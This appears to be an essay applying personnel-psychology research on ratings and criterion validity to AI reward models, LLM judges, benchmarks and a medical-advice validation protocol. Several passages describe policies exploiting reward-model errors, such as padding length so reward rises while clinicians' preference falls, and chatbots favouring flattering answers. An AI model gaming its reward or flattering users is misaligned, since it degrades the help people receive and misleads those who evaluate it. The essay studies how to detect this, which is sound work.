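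In *Raters Who Pursue Different Goals Give Different Ratings*, Murphy, Cleveland and colleagues (2004) tested whether students' goals affect how they rate their teachers. They measured 19 goals at the start of a semester and collected the ratings at the end. After they allowed for differences between teachers, the students' goals explained another 8% of the variance in ratings. A hiring test would have to correlate 0.28 with supervisors' ratings to explain as much of their variance. The students stated their goals before they knew the teachers well, so the goals probably didn't just reflect how much they liked the teachers.

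Raters have an obvious goal when their ratings affect pay. In *Where all the Children are Above Average*, Jawahar and Williams (1998) found that raters inflate ratings used for pay and promotion. The inflation was greater in workplaces than in laboratories, and when practising managers rated real subordinates.

The evidence is less clear on whether this leniency makes ratings a worse criterion. Jawahar and Williams cite one meta-analysis in which job interviews correlated 0.47 with ratings collected for research but only 0.36 with ratings collected for administrative decisions. Another found the opposite for intelligence tests, with correlations of 0.57 for research ratings and 0.83 for administrative ones, but the second figure came from only 581 people. A third found that the purpose of the ratings hardly mattered for personality tests. These mixed results make sense if much of the inflation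 is uniform, because adding the same amount to everyone's rating does not change the correlations.

Uneven inflation does more harm than uniform inflation. HKUST (2010), a university in Hong Kong, describes experiments in which raters distorted their scores to serve goals such as fairness or motivating the people they rated. They raised the scores of weak performers much more than those of strong ones. If two employees deserve a 3 and a 6, and their supervisor adds two points for the first and half a point for the second, the gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 1.5. Asking her to compare the two employees would remove any inflation they share, but it would not correct the narrowed gap.

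In 2015 two teams of psychologists and managers debated at SIOP's annual conference whether employers should abolish ratings, and they published their arguments the following year. The team for abolition called ratings a failed experiment, arguing that better scales and training had achieved little, raters still disagreed, and supervisors had strong incentives to inflate their ratings. Managers were spending about 210 hours a year on appraisal and related work, which could cost a company with 10,000 employees more than $35 million a year. Eli Lilly, Adobe and Gap had already dropped annual ratings.

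The defenders replied that employers judge their staff whether or not they record a number. Some companies that claimed to have abolished ratings still asked managers to recommend a pay rise for each employee, which amounts to a rating. They argued that the alternatives were worse, because written comments are less reliable than scores, and counts of output nearly always miss part of the job. They also pointed to thousands of validation studies in which ratings collected for research had served as a useful criterion.

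People who want to abolish performance ratings have a good case against ratings that decide somebody's pay, but it applies much less to ratings that only a researcher will see. Most hired AI raters are closer to the second situation, since they have no relationship with the chatbot to protect and don't care whether it gets a high rating. Their own pay creates different problems. Paying per comparison rewards speed, and paying for agreement with other raters rewards guessing what the others will say. Paying for correct verdicts avoids both problems, but someone has to know which verdicts are correct. Even then it may not be enough. Wen and colleagues found that raters with such a bonus accepted more wrong answers from a trained policy than from an untrained one.

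Screening filters out careless raters quite well. Suppose a developer gives applicants 20 comparisons with known answers and hires those who get at least 16 right. An applicant who is right 85% of the time has an 83% chance of passing, and one who is right 65% of the time has a 12% chance. If applicants are evenly split between the two kinds, about 88% of those hired will be the more accurate kind. But the developer or her colleagues chose the known answers, and if they prefer long responses, the screening will select raters who share that preference.

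Feedback from users replaces some of these problems with others. A user knows what she needed and may find out whether the advice worked, so her judgement is less deficient than a stranger's. But any flattery in the reply is directed at her, and some users, like the Chatbot Arena voters who marked down refusals, want the chatbot to do things it should refuse. Hired raters have less at stake, but they know less about what the user needed and whether the advice worked. A developer who uses both can at least look for features that users reward and hired raters don't, though she can't tell from a difference alone which group is right.

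### What a rubric can state

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria that people or AI models use to score a response. It is the nearest AI equivalent of a behaviourally anchored scale. For a question about medication, a rubric might award four points for the right dose, three for a warning about other drugs and one for plain language. A rater's general liking for long answers is less likely to affect the score, because length isn't on the list. But a response earns nothing for a quality that nobody listed, so a rubric may reduce contamination by making the criterion more deficient.

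The two faults can be equally large when measured, as is usual, by correlation with quality. Suppose a rubric perfectly captures the part of quality that people can put into words, which accounts for 80% of the variance in quality. The other 20% is tacit and unrelated to that part. The rubric's scores then have a correlation of √0.8, or 0.89, with quality. A reward that captures all of quality but adds half a point for each unit of length, as in the earlier example of contamination, has exactly the same correlation.

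Training can make the contaminated reward and the rubric differ in how well they track quality. When length varied four times as widely, the contaminated reward's correlation with quality fell to 0.45. The rubric's correlation doesn't change in this case, because length isn't part of its score. It falls only if the policy learns to satisfy the written criteria at the expense of the unwritten ones. If the unwritten part of quality came to vary as much as the written part, with a correlation of −0.6 between them, the rubric's correlation with quality would also fall to 0.45. So a rubric works well when the unwritten criteria matter little or the policy is unlikely to neglect them.

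Spangher and colleagues provide the best evidence on how large the unwritten part is. They divide people's preferences for a text into four parts:

preference = what a program can check + what a written criterion can state + shared taste that neither captures + personal taste and noise

Programs and written criteria together accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Written criteria accounted best for the choices of editors and prize juries and worst for the votes of large communities. The share they missed tended to grow with the number of people judging (a rank correlation of 0.46).

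Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a community shares but cannot write down. They may be right, but fashions could produce the same pattern if they have more influence in large communities.

They also report that a preference model loses more of people's unstated preferences as it gives more weight to stated criteria, but learning the unstated preferences doesn't make it lose the stated ones in the same way. This favours using a rubric alongside people's overall verdicts instead of replacing them. The result is about models that predict preferences, and doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on such a model would lose the same qualities.

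Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, use written criteria to build response pairs in which one stated criterion should explain the preference. An ordinary preference label doesn't record why a response won. If the winner cites primary sources, explains them clearly and is longer, the label rewards all three.

Take the criterion "cite primary sources". A language model first writes requests for which sources might matter, and several models answer each request, giving 20 responses. The language model then scores every response twice on a scale from 1 to 10. In one prompt it sees the criterion and scores how well the response meets it. In the other it doesn't see the criterion and scores overall quality. Two filters follow:

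- The request stays only if responses that meet the criterion also score higher on overall quality, by between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. A poem, for instance, is unlikely to get better by citing sources.
- For each pair, the method divides the gap on the criterion by that gap or the overall gap, whichever is larger. A pair that differs by 3 points on the criterion and 6 overall gets 0.5, below the cut-off of 0.6, because something else probably explains much of the difference.

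Wang and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on 20,000 of these pairs and compared it with the same model trained on 35,000 pairs labelled by people, from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The model trained on synthetic pairs did slightly better on following instructions (86.3% against 84.5% on one test) and much better on creative writing (74.5 against 59.0). On medical questions, training on 2,000 synthetic pairs worked as well as training on the 35,000 human-labelled pairs.

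This result is promising, but it doesn't show that written criteria can replace raters. The general criteria came from HelpSteer3, so the standard still came from human labels, along with any preference for length or confidence that a criterion could express. The legal criteria came from Chinese statutes, so they are a better example of doing without labels, and they also improved the model. However, the two datasets differed in their responses as well as their labels, and each result comes from a single training run. The creative-writing test is also scored by an AI judge, which could favour pairs selected by another AI judge.

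The filtering method compares the gap between two responses on one criterion with the gap in their overall scores, but it doesn't establish whether one caused the other. Suppose one response beats another by 5 points on citing sources and by 3 points overall, but the 3 points are entirely due to its length. The ratio is 5/5, so the pair still passes with a perfect score. The first filter also discards any criterion that the judge doesn't associate with better answers. If the judge can't detect wrong doses, a criterion about doses may never reach the training data.

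### Language models as raters

Language models can apply a rubric to millions of responses without the fatigue that affects human raters. Three studies from 2026 tested them with the methods psychologists use on human raters. Newer models have since been released, so the kinds of error the studies found matter more than the figures.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis before having 12 models score student essays. The main set was 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored each essay three times. The models differed widely in severity. An essay that human graders scored at 600 would get an average of about 630 from the most lenient model and 411 from the harshest. Eleven of the 12 models were harsher than the human graders.

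Trained human raters are far more alike than the models. On a second set of 1,400 essays in English, the average scores of two trained raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Part of this difference is expected because there were 11 models and only two human raters, but after allowing for that, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

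Correlation with human scores, the usual measure of a model rater, would not have shown this because it ignores how harsh a rater is. On the Brazilian essays, all 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. But harshness matters a great deal to a student who needs 600 points to pass. For 56% of all essays, the human score was a pass and one cheap model's score was a fail. Using 100 essays with human scores to correct the model's average error cut this share to 10%, but raised the share that it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

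Severity matters much less in AI training, because it cancels out when the same model compares two responses. Some of the damage from model updates cancels out too. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet went from version 4.5 to 4.6, its scores fell by 133 points on average. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that is sensitive to severity, fell from 0.36 to 0.25. But its correlation with the human scores went from 0.51 to 0.53, so it ranked the essays about as well as before. Mixing scores from the two versions would therefore distort a developer's data, but the update might have little effect on comparisons. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted severity, and rescoring the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of them.

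Comparisons between model and human raters can easily mislead, as the evidence on halo shows. Sunkavalli first compared the models' halo on the Brazilian essays with human raters' halo on the English ones, and the models seemed to have more. When the models and two human raters scored the same English essays on the same qualities, no model had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Asking for each score in a separate prompt roughly halved the models' halo on the Brazilian essays.

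Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to the ratings that nine language models gave to social media comments. Each comment got ten ratings, on questions ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. More than 11,000 people had rated comments from the same collection. The language models ranked the comments in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but all nine were more likely than the median person to rate a comment as hateful.

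The models also applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their other ratings predicted, and were generally less likely to rate a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. On these extreme questions, a higher option among the five answers didn't consistently mean a more hateful comment. Yet the models agreed well with each other about violence (an alpha of 0.76), so high agreement between models is weak evidence that they are using a scale properly. People had trouble with the genocide question too, and the researchers who built the questionnaire had reduced it to two options.

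Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models less likely to flag comments, although the change was statistically clear only for the four least capable. Relative to the human scale, every model was more likely to flag comments about Muslims, and the models were generally less likely to flag comments about gay people. These differences between groups cancel out if a developer compares two responses about the same group, but not if she uses a model to decide which responses are too hateful to allow. Because human ratings set the scale, the differences could come from mistakes by the people rather than the models.

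In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. It rated 61% as having "met expectations", 37% as having exceeded them, and none as unsatisfactory. Real managers rate their staff in much the same way. Nearly all these executives may have been adequate, so the researchers then told the model to give the lowest rating to the worst fifth. It gave that rating to only 0.2% of them, or 0.8% when it rated five executives at once.

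The model did much better when it had definite evidence to work from. In an earlier experiment, supervisors saw a worker's results on ten of 100 distorted images and estimated how many of the 100 the worker had transcribed correctly. Their ratings were 9.7 points higher when they knew that the rating would decide the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini received the same information and gave the same ratings with or without a bonus. Its ratings were also closer to the truth than the supervisors' on average, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 with one. This is the clearest advantage over people in any of the three studies, although the task amounts to a statistical estimate and has little in common with judging advice.

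Since GPT-5-mini was lenient to executives and 11 of 12 models were harsh to students, language models have no general tendency toward leniency or harshness. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that GPT-5-mini learned its leniency from the polite way people write about managers. If so, a model's severity may depend on how people usually write about whatever it is rating.

| Fault | Human raters | Language models in these studies |
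|---|---|---|
| Some raters are harsher than others | Yes | Yes, much more so than trained essay raters |
| Scores bunch in the middle | Yes | Yes, when there is no objective standard |
| Halo | Yes | Yes, probably no more than in people |
| Ratings rise when they decide someone's pay | Yes | Not in the one model tested |
| The same rater gives a different score next time | Often | Much less in essay scoring |
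| The rater changes suddenly | Rarely | Yes, when the company updates the model |

The consistency in the fifth row is less valuable than it looks. Nine of the 12 essay-scoring models were dependable after a single attempt, and the other three after two. But repeating the scoring only gives a more precise estimate of the score a model tends to give. On three of the four sets of English essays, the best model came no closer to one trained rater's scores than the other trained rater did.

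Replacing people with one model also makes individual biases more harmful. One rater may like lists more than most people do, but such biases roughly cancel out over hundreds of raters. If one model produces every label, the reward model learns that model's biases in full. Some of these biases are stronger than people's. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, general-purpose chatbots chose flattering answers much more often than people did.

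A developer could use models from several companies, but their errors overlap. Based on the variance components Sunkavalli reports, the averaged scores of any two models on the Brazilian essays would correlate at about 0.77, well above their correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. Noise in the human scores explains some of the difference. On the English essays, the two trained raters' scores correlated at 0.62 or more. If the Brazilian human scores were that reliable, and the models had nothing in common except the ability to detect real quality, the models' scores should have correlated with the human scores at about 0.69. The actual correlations were lower, which suggests that the models share criteria for good writing that the human graders don't. Adding more models would measure those criteria more precisely, but only people or some outside check could show whether they are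 better or worse than the graders' criteria.

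## How a reward model can be validated without a perfect standard

A developer who doubts her raters can check the reward model against a panel of experts, but then she needs a way to check the panel. Psychologists have faced the same regress. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) borrowed the phrase "infinite frustration" for trying to check every criterion against a more ultimate one, and they proposed a way to avoid this.

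### Evidence from several imperfect measures

A *construct* is a quality, such as anxiety, that affects what people do but that no single measurement defines. Psychologists validate a measure of a construct by working out what else should be true if the measure is sound, and then checking whether it is true.

Cronbach and Meehl describe an invented test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career plans, which ambition ought to affect. None of these measures is a perfect criterion for anxiety, but together they make anxiety the better explanation.

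Psychologists now call correlations with related measures *convergent evidence*, and a lack of correlation with unrelated ones *discriminant evidence*. A third kind comes from experiments where the researcher changes the quality being measured and checks whether the score changes too. A reward model for medical advice should tend to agree with pharmacists who have checked the doses, and its scores should vary little with length when the content is the same. Its scores should also fall if someone inserts a wrong dose into a good reply. Bharadwaj and colleagues' paired rewrites and Mire and colleagues' dialect translations were experiments of this kind.

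A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. People first valued thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot. They then found that different observers got the same reading, and that thermometers revealed regularities touch could not, such as stable melting points. Now, when a thermometer and touch disagree, people trust the thermometer.

A reward model could become more accurate than its raters in the same way, but accuracy on held-out labels can't show this because it counts every disagreement with a label as the model's mistake. Suppose a model matches 750 of 1,000 labels. The developer could have experts judge the 250 disputed pairs without knowing who chose which response. If the experts side with the model on 150, it is probably better than the raters where the two differ. The experts should also judge a sample of the 750 undisputed pairs,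 since a bias the model learned from its raters would lead both to choose the same wrong response.

Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge a weakness in construct validation. If two measures that should agree do not, the fault may lie in either measure or in the theory that linked them. A developer can therefore excuse almost any bad result by blaming the experts, so she should write down in advance which results would count against her reward model.

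### Five standards for comparing measures

An employer who can't find a perfect criterion still has to choose among imperfect ones. Gottfredson proposes comparing them on five standards:

- *Validity* covers two questions: what kind of performance the measure captures, and whether that kind of performance serves the organisation's goals.
- *Reliability* has its usual meaning.
- *Susceptibility to compromise* is how easily validity or reliability declines with use.
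- *Financial cost* includes running the measure as well as developing it.
- *Acceptability* is whether workers, unions, regulators and others regard the measure as fair, which may have little to do with how valid it is.

The standards often conflict, and Gottfredson treats the final choice as a judgement about what the organisation values and can afford. Preference labels from hired raters are relatively cheap, but the public would more readily accept judgements from a panel of doctors, whether or not they were more valid.

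The third standard matters most for reward models. Gottfredson describes several ways a measure can deteriorate. Examiners can become careless or lenient over the years, and people can learn the questions in advance or behave differently because they know someone is assessing them. Employers can limit the damage by retraining examiners, revising the questions and using alternative versions of a test.

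Reinforcement learning gives the model being trained many chances to exploit the reward model's errors, like an applicant who can sit the same test a million times and see her mark after every answer. Validity measured before training therefore describes the reward model at its best. A developer also needs to know how quickly validity declines during training, which she can learn only by comparing rewards with an independent measure at several points.

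### The military's hands-on tests

The US military built such an independent measure for its own jobs. In 1980 the Department of Defense told Congress that it had been miscalculating scores on the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, the written test that determined who could enlist. About 250,000 people had joined since 1976 who would not normally have qualified. Congress wanted to know how well they did their jobs, but the services had validated the test mainly against results in training. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), the services had largely assumed that test scores were linked to job performance.

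The Job Performance Measurement Project set out to establish it. The project cost many millions of dollars and tested more than 15,000 troops in about 30 of the military's 900 or more jobs. Its standard of comparison was the *hands-on test*, in which a soldier carries out real tasks while an examiner scores each step. Psychologists had long considered such tests the most convincing measure of performance but had seldom built them because they cost so much, according to the National Research Council.

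For each job, researchers started with 300 to 400 tasks and chose about 15. Marine riflemen moved between 14 stations, seven indoors and seven in the field, where they could not see or hear one another. Examiners had to learn not to help, since former supervisors tended to correct a mistake as soon as they saw it. Examiners also rotated between stations to stay alert.

The careful scoring worked. Two of the services analysed the sources of error and found almost no difference between examiners. The choice of tasks mattered much more, because a soldier who did well on one set of 15 might do worse on another. Adding tasks would have improved these tests far more than adding examiners. The same is probably true of AI responses when raters follow a detailed checklist. If so, a developer should spend her money on more prompts rather than more raters.

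The researchers then used the hands-on tests to judge cheaper measures, with these results from the National Research Council:

| Cheaper measure | Where the services compared it | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about how to do the tasks | Three Air Force jobs | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Written test of job knowledge | 15 Army, Marine and Navy jobs | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Written test of training content | Nine Army jobs | 0.14 to 0.58 |
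| Ratings | Nine Army jobs | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Ratings by supervisors, peers or the workers themselves | Navy and Air Force jobs | 0.09 to 0.45 |

Ratings, the most common criterion in civilian research, generally did worst. Low reliability explains only part of the gap between these figures and 1. For one group of Navy machinists, correcting both measures for unreliability raised the correlation between job knowledge and hands-on performance only from 0.43 to 0.55.

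Ratings can still be valuable when they disagree with hands-on scores. The project deliberately measured how well people *can* do a job, not how well they usually do it. A soldier who can maintain a vehicle perfectly but rarely bothers would get a high hands-on score and, deservedly, a low rating. The National Research Council notes that ratings may capture effort, leadership and discipline, which also matter to the services. Similarly, if a developer's reference measure checks only facts, labels that reward kindness to a frightened patient will look like noise.

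Even a hands-on score depends on judgement about how much each task should count. For riflemen, experts gave live rifle fire a quarter of the total weight. Scores on that task correlated only 0.13 with a composite of the enlistment test, compared with 0.51 for land navigation. If the experts had shifted weight from shooting to navigation, the enlistment test would have looked more valid even though everyone performed the same.

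The project also showed that a predictor can look more valid when the criterion resembles it. In all 13 jobs where researchers made the comparison, the enlistment test predicted written job-knowledge scores better than hands-on scores. The enlistment and job-knowledge tests were both multiple-choice tests on paper, so scores on both depended partly on whatever helps people do well on such tests. For riflemen, the choice of criterion also changed which ability was the best predictor. Technical ability best predicted hands-on performance, while verbal ability was very slightly ahead for the written test.

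A developer who checks a reward model against an AI judge takes the same risk, because both are usually language models. Gehrmann had several models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the human raters in the original dataset. Yet both models matched the human judgements less well than a much older model trained for the task. Their high agreement suggests that they relied on similar features of the text, which may not be the features that make a summary faithful.

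### Whether benchmark scores predict a good policy

Developers usually test reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with responses of known or agreed quality. Some benchmarks avoid the faults of preference labels, for example by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. But a high score is useful only if the reward model helps produce a good policy, so the benchmark needs validating too.

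There is fairly good evidence that benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model will be when developers use it only to choose among finished responses. *RM-Bench* (2024) compared reward models' benchmark scores with how much each reward model improved a language model through best-of-n sampling. Reward models with higher scores brought larger gains in both coding and mathematics.

Predicting the results of reinforcement learning is harder. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models that came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. These models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged in reinforcement learning. Even among reward models that matched the policy well, the benchmark was little help in choosing one. Six of them scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them had average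 results between 59.5 and 60.4. The policies' range may be small partly because some of the tests measure factual knowledge, which a better reward model can't supply.

*R-Align* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions. Rewards rose steadily in both cases, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed across general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests. One pair of models can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a policy can fail badly even when its reward model is accurate on benchmarks and its rewards rise during training.

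Benchmark scores are still somewhat informative. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that scores on the original RewardBench broadly tracked the quality of reward models, though a higher score did not always mean a better policy. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but answer length stayed much more stable when it had 72 billion. A benchmark of fixed responses can't reveal this exploitation directly, because it doesn't include a policy being trained to raise the scores.

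Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Misranking two responses the policy would almost never write may do no harm, while an error about a common response can affect every step of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors are harmless or even help the policy improve, and proposes versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

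Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result in *Probing Preference Representations*. They tested whether a simple classifier could read six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness, from a reward model's internal representation of a response. They then trained a policy with each of ten reward models. For every quality, the classifier's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the policy's responses beat those of the original model.

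This is encouraging, but the ten reward models came from just two base models and five amounts of training data. More data probably improves a reward model in many ways at once, so almost any sensible test might have predicted the results. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.35. And a classifier may detect that a response is incorrect even if the reward model doesn't use that information to compute the score.

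How developers summarise a benchmark's results may also matter. Gehrmann reports that Frick and colleagues, who created the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations in 2024, found that pessimistic summaries, which emphasise a reward model's weakest results, predicted the trained policy's performance better than averages did. Suppose one reward model is right 90% of the time on coding and mathematics but only 50% on advice, while another is right 75% of the time on all three. The first has the higher average, at 77%, but the second may be the safer choice because training can exploit the first model's weakness on advice.

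Gehrmann argues that reward-model researchers are repeating work from an older field. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have long built automatic metrics, which, like reward models, score texts, and have tested them against human judgement every year. In a sample of papers from the two fields, fewer than a tenth of the citations crossed from one to the other. Reward-model researchers can miss useful tools as a result. For example, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better Chinese translation 86% of the time on a difficult reward-model benchmark, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. The older metric did much worse on translations into English, so there is a stronger case for borrowing the older field's ideas than its metrics.

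One useful test is whether a larger gap between two scores reflects a larger difference in quality. RewardBench 2 checks only whether the best response gets the highest score, but training also depends on how much higher that score is. Gehrmann doubts that general benchmarks can rank reward models built for different purposes, since one company may want a chatbot to refuse requests that another would allow.

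On this evidence, benchmarks are reasonable for rejecting poor reward models but not for choosing among good ones. To make that choice, developers should train a policy with each reward model and judge the policies' outputs.

### Which practices transfer from personnel selection

Developers could adopt several of the personnel psychologists' practices almost unchanged. One is to analyse the work before deciding how to judge it. The military project began with lists of tasks. A developer could collect real requests, have subject experts sort them into types, and agree on what a good reply to each type must do before anyone writes guidelines for raters. The National Research Council favoured choosing tasks at random within each type, because researchers can then calculate a margin of error for the whole job. The services mostly let experts choose, because they feared missing essential tasks.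 A developer can use both methods if she reports the results for the experts' additions separately.

Repeated items, reworded items and overlapping raters are also easy to add. In a project with 10,000 comparisons, raters could repeat 300 after a few weeks and judge reworded versions of another 300, and a second rater could judge 400 of the originals. This would add a tenth to the cost and show how much of the disagreement is stable.

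In *E Pluribus Unum?*, Cucina and Hayes (2024) argue that a criterion should combine several methods as well as several raters. They cite the US Drug Enforcement Administration, where supervisors' ratings of candidates for promotion averaged "almost a perfect 5". More supervisors would not have made those ratings more informative, but a test of job knowledge or a work sample might have. For AI responses, the methods could include preference labels, fact-checking and a test of what readers understood. Combining these methods is useful because they are unlikely to share all the same faults.

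Psychologists also check for *differential prediction*, where the same test score predicts different levels of performance for different groups. This check transfers well to reward models, and AI developers can do it better than the military could because they can collect more prompts from any group with too little data. Seven of the 21 military jobs that the National Research Council examined had hands-on results for fewer than 25 minority recruits. A correlation of 0.30 among 25 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

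Checking whether a reward model is fair to different groups requires a carefully chosen criterion. In the military data, the average gap between Black and non-minority personnel was 0.85 standard deviations on the enlistment test's measure of general ability and 0.78 on written job-knowledge tests, but only 0.36 on hands-on tests. Unreliable measurement shrinks such gaps, but even if the hands-on tests had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected gap would be about 0.51. Someone who compared the enlistment test only with another written test would have concluded that it reflected the gap in job performance accurately. Likewise, if an AI judge and a reward model both score replies in a dialect too low, comparing them will make the reward model look fair.

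An expensive reference measure, applied to a small sample, can also validate a reward model, as long as nobody trains the model on that measure. The hands-on tests remained a sound standard because no recruit's enlistment depended on them. If a developer uses experts' judgements to improve the reward model, she needs new judgements to test it.

Other practices from personnel psychology transfer badly to reward models. Personnel psychologists often pool hundreds of studies and apply the result to a new employer, assuming that a test that predicts performance in one office will predict it in a similar one. *RewardBench 2* found that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy it trains, so evidence from one training run is a weak guide to the next. The usual correction for range restriction also fails, because training changes how reward relates to quality.

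Employers can also wait for results, because a hiring test will probably still be in use when supervisors rate new employees a year later. A developer who waited a year to learn how people's decisions turned out would often be evaluating a model she had already replaced. She can use such results to improve her guidelines, but not to decide whether to release the current model. She also has to revalidate the reward model much more often, because the policy changes at every step of training, whereas an employer might repeat a validity study when a job changes.

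### A protocol for a medical-advice reward model

Suppose a developer wants a reward model for replies to questions about symptoms and medicines. Pharmacists, doctors and patients first sort 2,000 real questions into types and list what a good reply to each must contain. The developer then draws 400 questions at random within the types and has the starting policy write two replies to each.

Two clinicians judge every pair of replies separately, without seeing the rewards. They use reference books and a checklist that covers, for example, whether the dose is right and whether the reply would send someone with an emergency to hospital. A third clinician decides the pairs they disagree on. If the first two agree on 85% of pairs and err independently, even a perfect reward model would match either of them on only about 92% of pairs.

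The closest equivalent of a hands-on test is to ask people what they would do after reading the advice. For 200 of the questions, five members of the public read each reply and say what they would do next. Different people read the two replies to the same question. A clinician who has not seen the replies marks whether each planned action is safe.

The developer also edits 200 good replies, inserting a wrong dose in one version and empty phrases in another. Finally, she collects 400 questions from people writing in a second language, and 400 new questions at each of three points during training. Before she looks at any results, she records what would count against the reward model:

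| Check | Sample | Result that would count against the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians | 400 pairs | Below 75%, or no better than always picking the longer reply |
| Readers' planned actions | 200 pairs, five readers per reply | Safe actions are no more common after the higher-scoring reply |
| Wrong dose inserted | 200 replies | The score falls in fewer than 90% of cases |
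| Empty phrases added | 200 replies | The score rises in more than 57% of cases |
| Questions in a second language | 400 further pairs | Agreement with clinicians is more than 6 points lower |
| Replies from the trained policy | 400 new pairs at each of three points | The reward keeps rising while clinicians' preference for the new replies falls |

Some of these limits come from sampling error. With 400 pairs, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 6. If padding made no difference, the score would rise for about half of 200 padded replies, and seldom for more than 57% of them. The other limits are judgements about how much error is tolerable.

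The last check is the most important, because it tests the reward model on replies that the model helped to produce. At each point, clinicians compare a reply from the current policy with one from the starting policy. Suppose the reward model scores the new reply higher in 70% of pairs at the first point, 82% at the second and 91% at the third, while clinicians prefer it in 62%, 66% and 58%. The fall from 66% to 58% is larger than chance would usually produce. The developer should go back to the policy from the second point, even if the reward model passed every other check.

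The clinicians would judge 2,000 pairs in all. With two clinicians each spending 20 minutes on every pair, this would take about 1,330 hours and cost about $200,000 at $150 an hour, not counting the third clinician or the readers. That is a lot for a small company, but far less than the military spent.

The protocol would still be poor at finding rare dangerous replies. If clinicians find none among 400, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%, or 7,500 in a million conversations. Evaluators should therefore also write questions designed to provoke dangerous replies, and report those results separately, since they don't show how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

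The clinicians and the readers may also disagree. A reply that lists every possible interaction may satisfy a pharmacist but leave a patient unsure whether to take her tablet. The developer has to decide whether the chatbot is mainly meant to give complete answers or to help readers make safe decisions, and she should decide before she knows which choice makes her reward model look better.
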